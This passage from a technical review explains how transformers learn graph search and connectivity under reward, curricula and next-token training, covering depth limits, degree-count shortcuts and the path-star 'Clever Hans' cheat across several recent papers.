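The transformer's input has one column per move, with the previous node, the action, the new node and its label. One head compares the current node with the previous nodes and retrieves the actions that the agent took there. The other head compares labels and detects whether the agent is at a wrong leaf. In the hand-built version, with sharp attention, the scores at an inner node are

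score(child i) = q/k − p × (share of the retrieved actions that went to child i)

score(up) = −q

where p is the penalty for repeating a move and q is the strength of the label signal. At a wrong leaf the label signal changes sign, so "up" scores highest. If the agent has tried all k children, each has a share of 1/k and loses only p/k points. "Up" then wins only if p is greater than (k + 1)q.

The researchers decide in advance which slots each head can compare and which it can read. During training, the model still has to learn the matches and how to use the retrieved actions and labels.

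### What depth 2 teaches

Training starts on trees of depth 1, where an untrained agent often succeeds by luck. With k = 3, it picks each of its four actions with equal probability, so it finds the goal on its first move a quarter of the time. On a tree of depth 4, it would go straight to the goal only once in 256 attempts.

The theorem shows that training on depth-1 trees can make the agent as reliable as desired on those trees, but its success rate on trees of depth l is then only of order 1/k^(l−1). With k = 3 and l = 4, this is about 4%. The agent has learned to leave a wrong leaf and try another child, but it does not leave an inner node whose children are all wrong, so it has to choose the right branch by luck at every level except the last.

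A model cannot learn this move from depth-1 trees. Their only inner node is the root, where going up is impossible, and the goal is always one of the root's children.

The learned weights show how the error arises. Besides the penalty p for a tried child, depth-1 training gives every other child a bonus of about p/(k − 1). As long as one child is untried, the penalty and the bonus both favour it. Once the agent has tried all of them, they cancel. With k = 3, p = 60 and q = 10, the scores at an inner node are:

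| Children tried | After depth 1: tried / untried | Hand-built: tried / untried | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 3.3 | – / 3.3 | −10 |
| 1 | −56.7 / 33.3 | −56.7 / 3.3 | −10 |
| 2 | −11.7 / 33.3 | −26.7 / 3.3 | −10 |
| 3 | 3.3 / – | −16.7 / – | −10 |

The two versions make the same choices until the last row. There the depth-1 agent repeats a child, which ends the attempt, while the hand-built agent goes up.

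On a depth-2 tree, the agent can exhaust one branch while the goal is in another, and then only attempts that go up can earn the reward. In this second stage, the researchers train only the weights that turn retrieved actions into scores. The bonus shrinks relative to the penalty until "up" wins at an exhausted node. (The paper's main text blames the label weights for the earlier failure, but the proof in its appendix points to this bonus, and the second stage leaves the label weights unchanged.)

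After this stage, the success rate is at least 1 − ε on every full tree up to a chosen depth L, wherever the goal is. In a full tree each node has k children or none, so the guarantee covers lopsided trees, although training used only perfect ones. Deeper trees require more decisions of the same kind.

Depth-1 training also permits a shortcut. All earlier downward moves started at the root, so the agent can work out which children it has tried by averaging over its past actions, without checking which node it was at each time. In the first phase of the proof, the weights that match node names stay close to zero even as the success rate rises above 1 − 1/k. They grow only later, as training continues to extreme precision. The formal theorem assumes that ln(1/ε) is at least e^k, which for k = 10 means an ε below 10^−9,500. The researchers argue that the result also holds for larger ε but do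 not write out that case in full.

### The cost of a deeper guarantee

The second stage continues until the failure rate on depth-2 trees is below ε^1.02/k^L, which takes at most on the order of k^L/(ηε^1.1) steps, where η is the learning rate. The factor k^L appears because a tree of depth L can have k^L leaves, and a search that visits most of them has to make that many decisions without a mistake. For k = 3, raising L from 4 to 8 multiplies the bound by 81. Training time therefore depends on the depth of the test trees, even though the agent trains only on shallow ones. The vocabulary must also contain enough names for the largest tree.

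The researchers tested this with k = 3, L = 4 and 131 node names. They trained the agent for 1,000 steps on depth 1 and 49,600 steps on depth 2, with 256 attempts per step. During training, they regularly tested it on 128 random full trees of each depth from 1 to 4. They report that the results agreed with the theory overall and that the weights approached the hand-built pattern. A tree of depth 4 can have 81 leaves, compared with nine in the largest training trees. However, in the second stage they also trained the name-matching weights, which the theorem keeps fixed. This sped up training and probably helped to replace the depth-1 shortcut.

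In another experiment, some branches were more likely than others to contain the goal, and the reward shrank with every extra move. The agent learned to try the more likely branches first. It had stored a statistic of its training trees in its weights, but its search was still correct because it could backtrack when a likely branch did not contain the goal. The paper proves that this order is optimal and that the transformer can implement it, but only the experiment shows that the transformer learns it through training.

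### Why reward needs easy examples

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies chain identification, a task in which the prompt contains the graph. The prompt lists the edges of two separate directed chains of n nodes each, in any order, followed by a start node. The network writes one node at a time until it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if that node is the end of the chain containing the start node. Each prompt assigns the node names at random.

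The step-by-step rule is to follow the edge out of the current node. The network could also get the reward by wandering back and forth on the correct chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can implement either method with a success rate close to 1. They then ask which one policy gradient finds.

The answer depends on how many training examples start near the end of a chain. The s-simplicity mass of a training set is the probability that the start node is at most s edges from the end of its chain. For n = 12 and a uniformly chosen start, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 36%.

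A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the network moves forward with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise jumps to a random place. After a jump, the symmetry between the chains makes it equally likely to finish at either end. From a distance of d edges, the chance of a correct answer is therefore

½ + ½ × 0.8^d

The table shows how much this chance improves when the probability of a forward step rises from 0.80 to 0.81.

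| Distance to the end | Chance of a correct answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.500007 | 0.000006 |
| 100 | 0.5000000001 | 0.0000000003 |

At a distance of 100, a slightly better rule earns almost no extra reward, so policy gradient gets almost no learning signal. Near the end of a chain, the same improvement increases the reward noticeably.

For a one-layer network with linear attention, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove one condition under which training succeeds and another under which it stalls. If a share c of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, training makes every step a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε after a time of order n²/(cε²). This holds for every start node, including those much further from the end than most of the start nodes used in training. If no example starts within a fixed fraction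 of the chain length from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The positive result has an extra condition that excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, though the researchers suspect that only their proof needs this condition. The network must also start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps, so the theorem shows that reward can strengthen this preference, not that it can create it.

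The rule transfers from short to long distances partly because of the architecture. The theorem's network chooses the next node using only the current node and the listed edges. By symmetry, training changes only three attention scores: one for an edge that starts at the current node, one for an edge that ends there and one for all other edges. The network therefore cannot learn the forward step near the end of a chain without also learning it everywhere else.

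One experiment removed some of this help by training the attention and value matrices together from tiny random values. The chains had 12 nodes, and every training example needed at most four steps. On tests with up to 4, 8 and 11 steps, the network solved every example by following the chain. The 24 names allow about 3 × 10²³ different graphs, so it could not have memorised them. A network trained on all distances from 1 to 11 did slightly worse, answering 99.3% of examples correctly and traversing the complete chain in 94.2%. These tests used longer paths and new labellings, but every graph had the same size and shape.

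The researchers found a similar pattern in two language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models had to compute a variable from a shuffled system of 15 equations modulo 2, in which a variable could depend on two others. The difficulty of a problem is the length of the longest chain of dependencies that leads to the answer. All the test problems had length 14:

| Lengths in training | Qwen | Llama |
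|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on the hardest problems alone left both models close to the 50% accuracy of guessing, since the answer is always 0 or 1. With three difficulty levels in each training set and the same share of the hardest problems, Qwen reached 96.8% when the set included easier levels and 52.9% when all three were hard, so variety does not explain the difference. Training only on very easy problems also failed, which the theory for single chains does not predict.

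### What a curriculum saves

A curriculum presents training tasks in order of difficulty, as in the two stages of the hidden-tree experiment. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this order can reduce the number of training samples needed. In its model, a solution consists of K steps and a decision to stop, with about d options each time. An untrained network therefore finds the correct sequence with a probability of order 1/d^(K+1).

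The theory is tested on parity, where the network has to tell whether the number of ones at certain secret positions in its input is odd. A network that picks the wrong positions still gives the right answer half the time. The correct first choice therefore raises the average reward only slightly, and detecting a difference of size δ takes about 1/δ² samples. Training on the full task needs at least on the order of d^(2K+2) samples. A curriculum that adds one step at a time needs at most on the order of (K + 1)d², because the correct choice at each stage makes a difference of about 1/d. Starting with most of the solution as a hint and gradually shortening it has the same effect. With d = 8 and K = 3, either curriculum converged after 76 samples, compared with about 1.6 million for direct training.

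Bu and colleagues see the chain result as an example of the same principle, although Ran-Milo and colleagues mix easy and hard examples in no particular order. The parity experiment does not test transfer to new graphs, because the secret positions stay the same throughout training and the network can store them in its weights.

The benefit was also far smaller in language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 26.9% on three benchmarks of arithmetic, mathematics and block-stacking puzzles after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 29.0% and 28.5% with the two curricula. One likely reason is that a pretrained model can already solve some of the problems, so it does not start by guessing at random.

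### Reward on a single graph

Reward can also improve a network that stores a graph in its weights. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) return to the ALPINE setting of one fixed graph. They prove that policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 has the same loss as imitating the correct paths the network has just produced. Its advantage over ordinary imitation comes from exploration, which adds new paths to the data.

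These paths can fill gaps in the network's reachability table, but only if there are new routes to find. In the ALPINE example on the seven-node tree, the only training path to 5 started at 7. More attempts to get from 7 to 5 would only produce the edge 7→5 again, so the network would still not learn that the route from 4 to 5 passes through 7.

Wang and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer by imitation on about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes in a random 100-node graph with many routes. More imitation on the same data lowered its accuracy on unseen pairs, while policy gradient raised it. But policy gradient reinforces whichever correct path the network samples, so a path sampled more often by chance tends to become even more likely. The network eventually produced only one path for each training pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall. A penalty for moving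 away from the imitation-trained model preserved more variety in the paths but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

Q-learning, another form of reinforcement learning, can fill the gap in the seven-node tree. It gives each move a score that estimates the future reward and updates it towards

reward for the move + highest score available at the next node

Wang and colleagues use a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 1 for every edge that does not exist. For a network at node 4 with goal 5, the scores converge to these values:

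| Next node | Edge from 4 exists | Next node is the goal or leads to it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0 |
| 5 | no | yes | 0 |

The score for moving to 7 comes from the later move from 7 to 5. Q-learning therefore passes information about reachability back along the edges, which imitation did not do. In the simplified transformer analysed in the theory, the weights converge to the complete adjacency and reachability tables, up to constants that do not affect the choice of path.

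This requires much more feedback than whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on whether each edge is valid, and the theorem assumes that every combination of goal, current node and next node keeps being tried during training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete correct paths, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero, even on the training pairs. Without a penalty for false edges, a move to a high-scoring node also gets a high score, even when no edge leads there.

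The chain network in Ran-Milo and colleagues' work gets its edges from the prompt, so it can use the same weights when the nodes are relabelled. Even when Q-learning completes its tables, they describe only one labelled graph.

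## Answering without written steps: matrix powers or degree counts

Most of the networks in the last two sections search one move at a time. A network that has to answer a connectivity question immediately must do the whole search within its layers, so its depth limits how far it can search. Ye and colleagues calculated this limit for a simplified transformer. Their analysis also explains why two-layer networks that were almost perfect on random 20-node graphs failed on pairs of ten-node chains.

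### Powers of the adjacency matrix

Ye and colleagues use undirected graphs and give every node an extra edge to itself, so the adjacency matrix A has ones on its diagonal. The entries of A^k again count walks of k steps between nodes, but here a step may also stay in place. On the chain 1–2–3–4–5, the row for node 1 develops like this:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
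| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A⁴ | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Each multiplication reaches one node further along the chain. Because a walk can stay in place, an entry stays positive once it becomes positive. Once k is at least the diameter, the positive entries of A^k mark exactly the connected pairs.

Attention can take bigger steps than this. In the simplified model, which Ye and colleagues call a disentangled transformer, h is a table with one row per node. It starts as the identity matrix and A side by side. Each layer computes

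new columns = (1/n) × ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

and appends them to h. Here n is the number of nodes, W is the layer's matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. There is no softmax. The factor 1/n makes each match count for less in a larger graph, but it never changes which entries are positive. At the end, the model adds up all the n × n blocks of h and predicts a connection wherever the sum is positive.

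If W is the identity, a block A^m in h produces A^m × A^m × A^m = A^(3m). In graph terms, suppose each row lists the nodes within m steps. Attention matches two nodes if their lists overlap, which can happen when the nodes are up to 2m steps apart. It then copies the matched node's list, which extends up to m steps further.

On a chain of ten nodes, node 1's list covers nodes 1 to 4 after the first layer, and node 7's list covers nodes 4 to 10. Both lists contain node 4, so the second layer copies node 7's list into node 1's row, which then includes node 10, nine steps from node 1.

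One layer therefore covers distances up to 3, two layers up to 9, and L layers up to 3^L. Merging sets of reachable nodes, as in Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead construction, only doubles the distance with each layer.

### Why 3^L is also the limit

Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of non-negative weights does better. Every such L-layer network with at least (7/3) × 3^L + 2 nodes fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. For two layers, this means at least 23 nodes and a diameter of 10.

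The proof considers two kinds of network. The first never gives a positive score to two nodes in separate components, on any graph and in any layer. Information can then spread at most three times as far with each layer, so a network with L layers misses a pair at distance 3^L + 1. The second kind links two separate components on some graph. This false link needs at most 4 × 3^(L−1) nodes, or 12 for two layers. Keeping the edges among them that matter and arranging 11 other nodes in a chain of length 10 gives a new graph that has the required diameter and still produces the false link.

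This last step assumes that the weights are non-negative, so the chain can only add to the score of the false link. If weights could be negative, the chain might cancel that score, and the proof would no longer work.

Ye and colleagues did not restrict the weights in their experiments, but the trained networks still showed the same limit. Disentangled transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and those with three layers only on pairs up to 27 steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond 9 steps, though for standard transformers the limit has been measured, not proved.

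*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also finds that a logarithmic number of layers is enough, though with different constants. It proves that some transformer with d layers solves connectivity on every graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. A graph of 1,024 nodes would need 40 layers by this formula, while seven are enough in the model of Ye and colleagues. The figure of 40 comes from one construction and is not a minimum.

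There is also some reason to think that transformers need at least about log n layers to work for all graphs. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformer layers to rounds of communication between many computers with limited memory. All known methods for deciding connectivity in sparse graphs on such computers seem to need on the order of log n rounds. Computer scientists conjecture, but have not proved, that no faster method exists.

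### Wrong on two cliques

Ye and colleagues set out to explain a failure on graphs within this limit. They trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks saw a billion of the more than 10^57 possible graphs, each only once. A network's answer for a graph counted as correct only if it was right about every pair of nodes.

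The networks got almost no graph right on two separate cliques of ten nodes, as on the two chains. In a clique, every node has an edge to every other, so all distances within it are 1. The chains have a diameter of 9, which two layers can just cover. More layers and extensive tuning did not help.

To find out what such networks compute instead, Ye and colleagues analysed the weights of the disentangled transformer. Relabelling the nodes should only relabel the answer, and the symmetry argument from the training on relabelled trees applies here too. For non-negative weights, they prove that a layer respects every relabelling exactly when each n × n block of W has the form

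aI + bJ

where I is the identity and J is the matrix of all ones. Networks trained from random weights, without any such constraint, came close to this form.

The two parts do very different things. If we apply them to the block A in the first layer, the attention score for nodes i and j is

a × (number of shared neighbours) + b × (degree of i) × (degree of j)

where the degree is the number of neighbours and every node counts as its own neighbour. The a part is the algorithmic part, because it multiplies adjacency matrices and so follows edges. The b part ignores how the edges fit together and only counts them. On the two test shapes, the terms have these values:

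| Pair of nodes | Shared neighbours | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques | 0 | 100 |
| Adjacent, in the middle of a chain | 2 | 9 |
| In the middle of different chains | 0 | 9 |

The product of two nodes' degrees can be the same whether or not the nodes are connected. On random graphs, however, a high product suggests that they are connected, because nodes with many neighbours probably belong to the largest component. The degree count is therefore a shortcut in the sense used here.

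### Which graphs reward the degree count

For the training analysis, Ye and colleagues turn the final score z of a pair into a probability of connection, p = 1 − e^(−cz), where c is a positive constant. Let D be the amount by which a slightly larger degree part would raise the score of a pair. The loss then changes in proportion to

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − p)/p over connected pairs)

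If this is negative, training strengthens the degree part. The first sum penalizes false links, and the second rewards raising the scores of connected pairs.

Early in training, p is small for almost every pair. A connected pair with p = 0.01 has a factor of 99, so it counts as much as 99 unconnected pairs with the same D. Both parts of the weights grow during this phase, which took about 200 of 10,000 steps in a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight nodes.

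After that, the network is confident about the easy pairs, so their factor drops to almost zero (0.01 at p = 0.99) and the remaining pairs determine what happens. In a disconnected graph within capacity, meaning a diameter of at most 3^L, the algorithmic part can find every connected pair. The degree part then shrinks because the reward fades while the penalty for false links remains.

In a connected graph with a diameter above 3^L, the algorithmic part gives the most distant pairs a score of zero. Only the degree part can raise that score, and doing so causes no false positives because the graph has no unconnected pairs. Training on every such graph therefore pushes the network towards counting degrees.

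This explanation does not quite fit the failed experiment, because graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08 are almost never connected. On average, about four of the nodes have no edges. For a graph with one long component and a few isolated nodes, the outcome depends on which of the two sums is larger. The reward is probably often larger, because the isolated nodes have the lowest possible degree and the degree count raises their scores only a little.

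Ye and colleagues prove only part of the account of the two phases. For individual graphs, they prove which way the weights move when the degree part is zero. They also prove that a version of gradient descent with non-negative weights and a penalty on large weights approaches points where it can make no further progress. At such a point, the degree part is zero if the penalty for false links outweighs the reward there. They assume this condition rather than deriving it from the choice of training graphs.

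Even a network with no degree-counting part may not fully implement the matrix-power algorithm. The proofs show that such a network never marks nodes in separate components as connected, but not that training makes it find every connected pair up to distance 3^L.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The analysis suggests leaving graphs with a diameter above 3^L out of the training data. Ye and colleagues first tried this on one-layer disentangled transformers, which can cover a distance of 3. The algorithmic part then made up nearly 100% of the weights, measured by squared size.

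They also varied the diameter limit and tested the networks on pairs of shorter and longer chains:

| Largest diameter in training | Result on the chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | Correct on the shorter chains, failed on the longer ones |
| 3 (the capacity) | Good on both |
| 4 | Struggled on both |

Limiting training graphs to distances below the network's capacity is safe, but the network then does not learn to use the full reach of its layers. The best training set therefore includes graphs that use the full capacity and excludes those that exceed it. A deeper network could cover longer distances, but only if such distances occur in its training graphs.

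The exclusion does not have to be complete. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small share of graphs beyond capacity, the networks still had perfect accuracy on the two chains as long as the algorithmic part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer. When the training graphs had a diameter of at most 9, the model generalised to the two ten-node chains and did better on the two cliques. This is good evidence that the excluded graphs caused the failure, since the architecture stayed the same. It is evidence of transfer to new shapes but not to longer paths, because the test chains have a diameter of 9, the largest allowed in training.

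### When no small set of edges gives a clue

Random graphs contain many pairs of nodes that are close together, and the algorithmic part can start with those. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the two queried nodes are never close together. The graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes each, and the model must determine whether the two nodes are connected. If they are, they are always n steps apart.

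Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so degrees don't distinguish them. Any set of n − 1 edges also looks the same in both, so a network has to combine at least n edges to do better than guessing.

Abbe and colleagues generalise this idea with the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry a noticeable amount of information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer of reasonable size, trained from random weights, can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if this number stays constant as the input grows.

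They prove the negative half for a version of the task in which the graph is either one cycle of 3n nodes or three cycles of n nodes. In their experiments on the original task, training time seemed to grow exponentially with n. A network with 10 million parameters failed from n = 7 onward, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. At n = 7 the connected nodes are only seven steps apart, which two layers could cover in the model of Ye and colleagues, so the barrier limits what training can find rather than what the network can represent.

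Written steps remove the barrier if the training data includes them. The network easily learned the task from depth-first traces around the cycle, where three tokens are enough to determine each step. But a network trained on traces of six steps failed on traces of twelve, although the graphs always had 24 nodes. It generalised only when Abbe and colleagues hid every earlier step except the latest, so that each new step had to follow from the question and the current node.

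*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) applies the globality degree to images, including drawings of cycles. On one such dataset, a network needs at least 70% of the image on average to learn anything about the answer, compared with 10% for ordinary photographs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) matches the conjecture on cycles but not on the parity of a whole input. Parity has a low globality degree because the token counts give the answer, yet it is hard under the paper's bounds. The paper also notes that Abbe and colleagues assume attention in both directions, while most language models only attend to earlier tokens.

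### Starting with short distances

If the trouble is that long distances offer no clue at the start, a curriculum should help. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, using pairs of identical random trees with 20 nodes each. The prompt names the root of one tree and two candidate nodes, one from each tree. The candidates are in the same position in their trees, so they have the same depth and degree. The network has to say which one the root can reach, at a distance of 3 to 16 steps.

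They compared two-layer transformers with and without continuous thoughts, which are output vectors fed back into the network as input. At each stage of the curriculum, the distance grew by one step and the number of thoughts grew with it. They computed the loss only on the final answer.

| | Full difficulty from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one pass | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Continuous thoughts | 47.8% | 99.9% |

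Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Extra computation did not help without guidance, which is consistent with a second conjecture of Abbe and colleagues, but it helped once the network could build on shorter distances. The curriculum alone was not enough for a two-layer network. Some distances exceed even the limit of 9, and this network also had to join the two ends of each edge, which the network of Ye and colleagues does not have to do.

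Much deeper networks can benefit from a curriculum without generating any thoughts. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to choose the next step of a proof in a single pass. The proofs correspond to paths in a directed graph, and the lookahead is the number of search steps needed to tell the right branch from the wrong one. On lookaheads of up to 256, the small model Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy with a curriculum and about 45% without one.

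Progress slowed as the lookahead grew. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off, with a ceiling of 51 for Pythia-410M, 82 for Pythia-1.4B, 235 for Pythia-2.8B and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B. When they trained Qwen from random weights, the ceiling fell to about 120. These ceilings are extrapolated, and the largest Pythia model had only reached 133. By the 3^L formula, six layers would be enough for a distance of 256, so the ceilings probably reflect the limits of training more than the number of layers.

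The hardest graphs in this curriculum also had a simple shape, with one correct chain and one false one. With the same amount of computation, Qwen reached a lookahead of 128 on graphs with two branches, but only 72 with three and 64 with four. A larger Qwen model trained with the curriculum did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks than one trained without it. On NLGraph, which consists of graph problems, the model trained with the curriculum scored 43.7% and the other scored 46.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

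### Repeating one layer

A network can also gain depth by repeating the same layer as many times as the question needs. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained such a network to say whether one node can reach another in a directed graph. The edges mask the attention, so each node can attend only to its neighbours and itself. Information therefore moves exactly one edge per repetition, and the distance it covers cannot triple with each one.

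Training used distances of 1 to 5 edges and 5 to 8 repetitions. The network was perfect on distances of up to 8, or 1.6 times the training maximum, when it had at least as many repetitions as edges to cross. With one repetition too few, its accuracy fell to chance. At a distance of 10, accuracy was at chance regardless of the number of repetitions. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers reached 77% accuracy at a distance of 6 and was at chance from 8 onward.

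The collapse at distance 10 depends on the size of the network. The original vectors had 128 entries. With 256 entries, average accuracy at that distance was 84%, and with 384 it was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. Accuracy at distance 12 stayed at chance in every version Chen compared. The mask also helps, because the network never has to learn which nodes are neighbours.

Chen then changed the training to require an answer after every repetition, instead of only after the last one. After a single repetition, the network answered 65% to 69% of the questions about distance 12 correctly, although information can have crossed at most one edge. Chen suspects that it used cues such as the density of the graph or the degree of the start node. This fits the analysis of Ye and colleagues, since one repetition covers a distance of 1 and almost every question lies beyond that capacity. Requiring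 early answers also reduced accuracy at distance 10 from 84% to chance, even when those answers made up only a tenth of the loss.

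## Shortcuts in path-finding data

Counting degrees works as a shortcut because of the graphs that appear in training, but the format of the examples can also create a shortcut. A network that learns to write paths usually receives the correct earlier nodes at every step of training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which having these nodes removes nearly all the search.

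### One hard choice among five arms

The task uses the path-star graphs that the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues stored in their weights, but here the prompt lists the edges. In this example, five equal arms leave one centre:

```
8 → 3  → 14 → 6
8 → 11 → 2  → 9
8 → 5  → 16 → 1
8 → 13 → 7  → 4
8 → 10 → 15 → 12
```

The prompt gives the 15 edges in random order, then the start (8) and the goal (4). The correct path is 8, 13, 7, 4. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one edge ends at 4 and only one ends at 7.

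During training, the network predicts each node from the prompt and the correct nodes before it, a method known as teacher forcing.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes supplied | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | Choose one of five edges by tracing the arm back from 4 |
| 7 | 8, 13 | Follow the only edge out of 13 |
| 4 | 8, 13, 7 | Follow the only edge out of 7, or copy the goal |

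An untrained network that gives all 16 names the same probability has a loss of 3 × log 16, or about 8.3, on this example. Once it can follow a single edge forwards, it predicts 7 and 4 perfectly and only has to guess the first node from five candidates, which reduces the loss to log 5, or about 1.6. To remove the remaining loss, it has to learn the backward search using only the training signal from the first node.

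Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard because a partly correct search does not lower the loss. Suppose the network has ten possible lookups at each step, such as "the name two places before this one", and the search takes four steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations finds the right first node. Any other combination does no better than guessing, so the loss doesn't indicate which steps were right. Under these assumptions, the learning time grows exponentially with the length of the arms.

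A small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large and Mamba (an architecture without attention) each trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with random node names, until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of arms, or about 20% with five arms. The networks could follow edges forwards on unseen graphs, but they chose the first node of each path at random, so they must have memorised the first nodes of the training paths.

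Bachmann and Nagarajan call the forward edge-following the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave the networks a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. The networks then followed that arm to its end almost every time, wherever the goal was, except on some graphs with many arms.

Two changes to the training supported the diagnosis. In the first, the networks wrote the path from the goal to the centre, so each step had only one possible edge, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. In the second, dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier nodes, so the networks could no longer use those nodes to follow the arm. Most then failed to fit even the training data, but networks did learn the task on some of the easier graphs, starting with the nodes nearest the goal.

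### How extra help removes easier problems

Preventing the cheat is unnecessary. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million newly generated path-star graphs per run. Ordinary training failed even on graphs with nine nodes. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had already shown that such transformers can represent a solution, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

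Frydenlund attributes the failure to the loss of easier versions of the same problem. In the example, finding 13 from the goal takes two backward lookups. Finding 7 takes only one, so it would be good practice for finding 13. But training supplies 13 when the network has to predict 7, so the network can follow the edge from 13 to 7 without searching back from the goal. Frydenlund calls this effect of the extra information adulterated supervision.

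Several changes bring the easier problems back:

| Change to the training | How it creates easier searches |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the earlier path nodes | Without 13, the network has to find 7 by going back from 4 |
| Rank all the remaining path nodes at each step | The network has to look several edges ahead, not just one |
| Add side branches to the arm that leads to the goal | Each fork poses a smaller version of the original choice |
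| Allow any node on an arm to be the goal | Goals near the centre need only a short search |
| Mix graphs with arms of different lengths | Short arms need only a short search |

Each of these made the task learnable, at least on small graphs. Frydenlund ran five trials per setting and counted a trial as a success if the network got more than 95% of paths right. When any node can be the goal, the network still receives the correct earlier nodes as input and can still use the cheat, yet it learns to search. Ranking worked better than two other ways of predicting future nodes. But every method did worse as the arms became longer or more numerous.

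Smaller details of the data also mattered. Only 3 of 20 trials with varied goals succeeded when, as in the original experiments, the dataset was fixed, there were 100 possible names and the question came after the graph. Ordinary training could also succeed when the prompt listed each arm's edges in order from the centre outwards, with the edges of different arms mixed together. A token in these transformers can only draw on earlier tokens, so a random order makes it harder to join the edges.

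Extra written steps do not help if they leave out the easier problems. In one version, the network began by writing the first and last node of every arm as a pair, but only 4 of 80 trials succeeded. The networks learned which nodes were next to the centre and which were at the ends, and could sort them, but could not match each first node to the last node of the same arm. This matching requires no choice between arms, so Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in tracing an arm, not in planning. It is still unknown why a network cannot learn this from the first node alone.

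### Other objectives

Training a transformer to predict further ahead also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes each. With half a million examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, after which the second layer can find the edge that ends there.

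Another experiment used binary trees with a fork at every step, where the supplied nodes do not reveal the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data but still did worse than multi-token training in most settings, so the cheat explains only part of the difference between the two methods.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports experiments on graphs with five arms of length five. Training a network to predict up to four tokens ahead was not enough. Only a network trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear, an objective much like Frydenlund's ranking, reached perfect accuracy.

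In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary next-token training can work without changing the examples. They computed the loss on the whole sequence, including the edge list, instead of only on the answer. With up to 50 million fresh examples, the networks exceeded 95% accuracy in most settings, while training on the answer alone failed. It is not clear why predicting a shuffled edge list helps. Accuracy rose in two jumps, the first when the network learned to follow single edges and the second, much later, when it learned to choose the arm.

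Diffusion language models avoid most of this delay because they can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Trainin and colleagues' models started at the goal and worked backwards. On graphs with two long arms, their average accuracy per node was 99.96% when they filled in one node at a time, but only 36% when they filled in eight at a time. The models were searching by writing the path backwards, and could not do the same search in a few large steps. Training diffusion models can also be unstable. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models solved five-arm graphs on which left-to-right models stayed near 20% accuracy, but runs that did not find the backward order early could revert to guessing in forward order.

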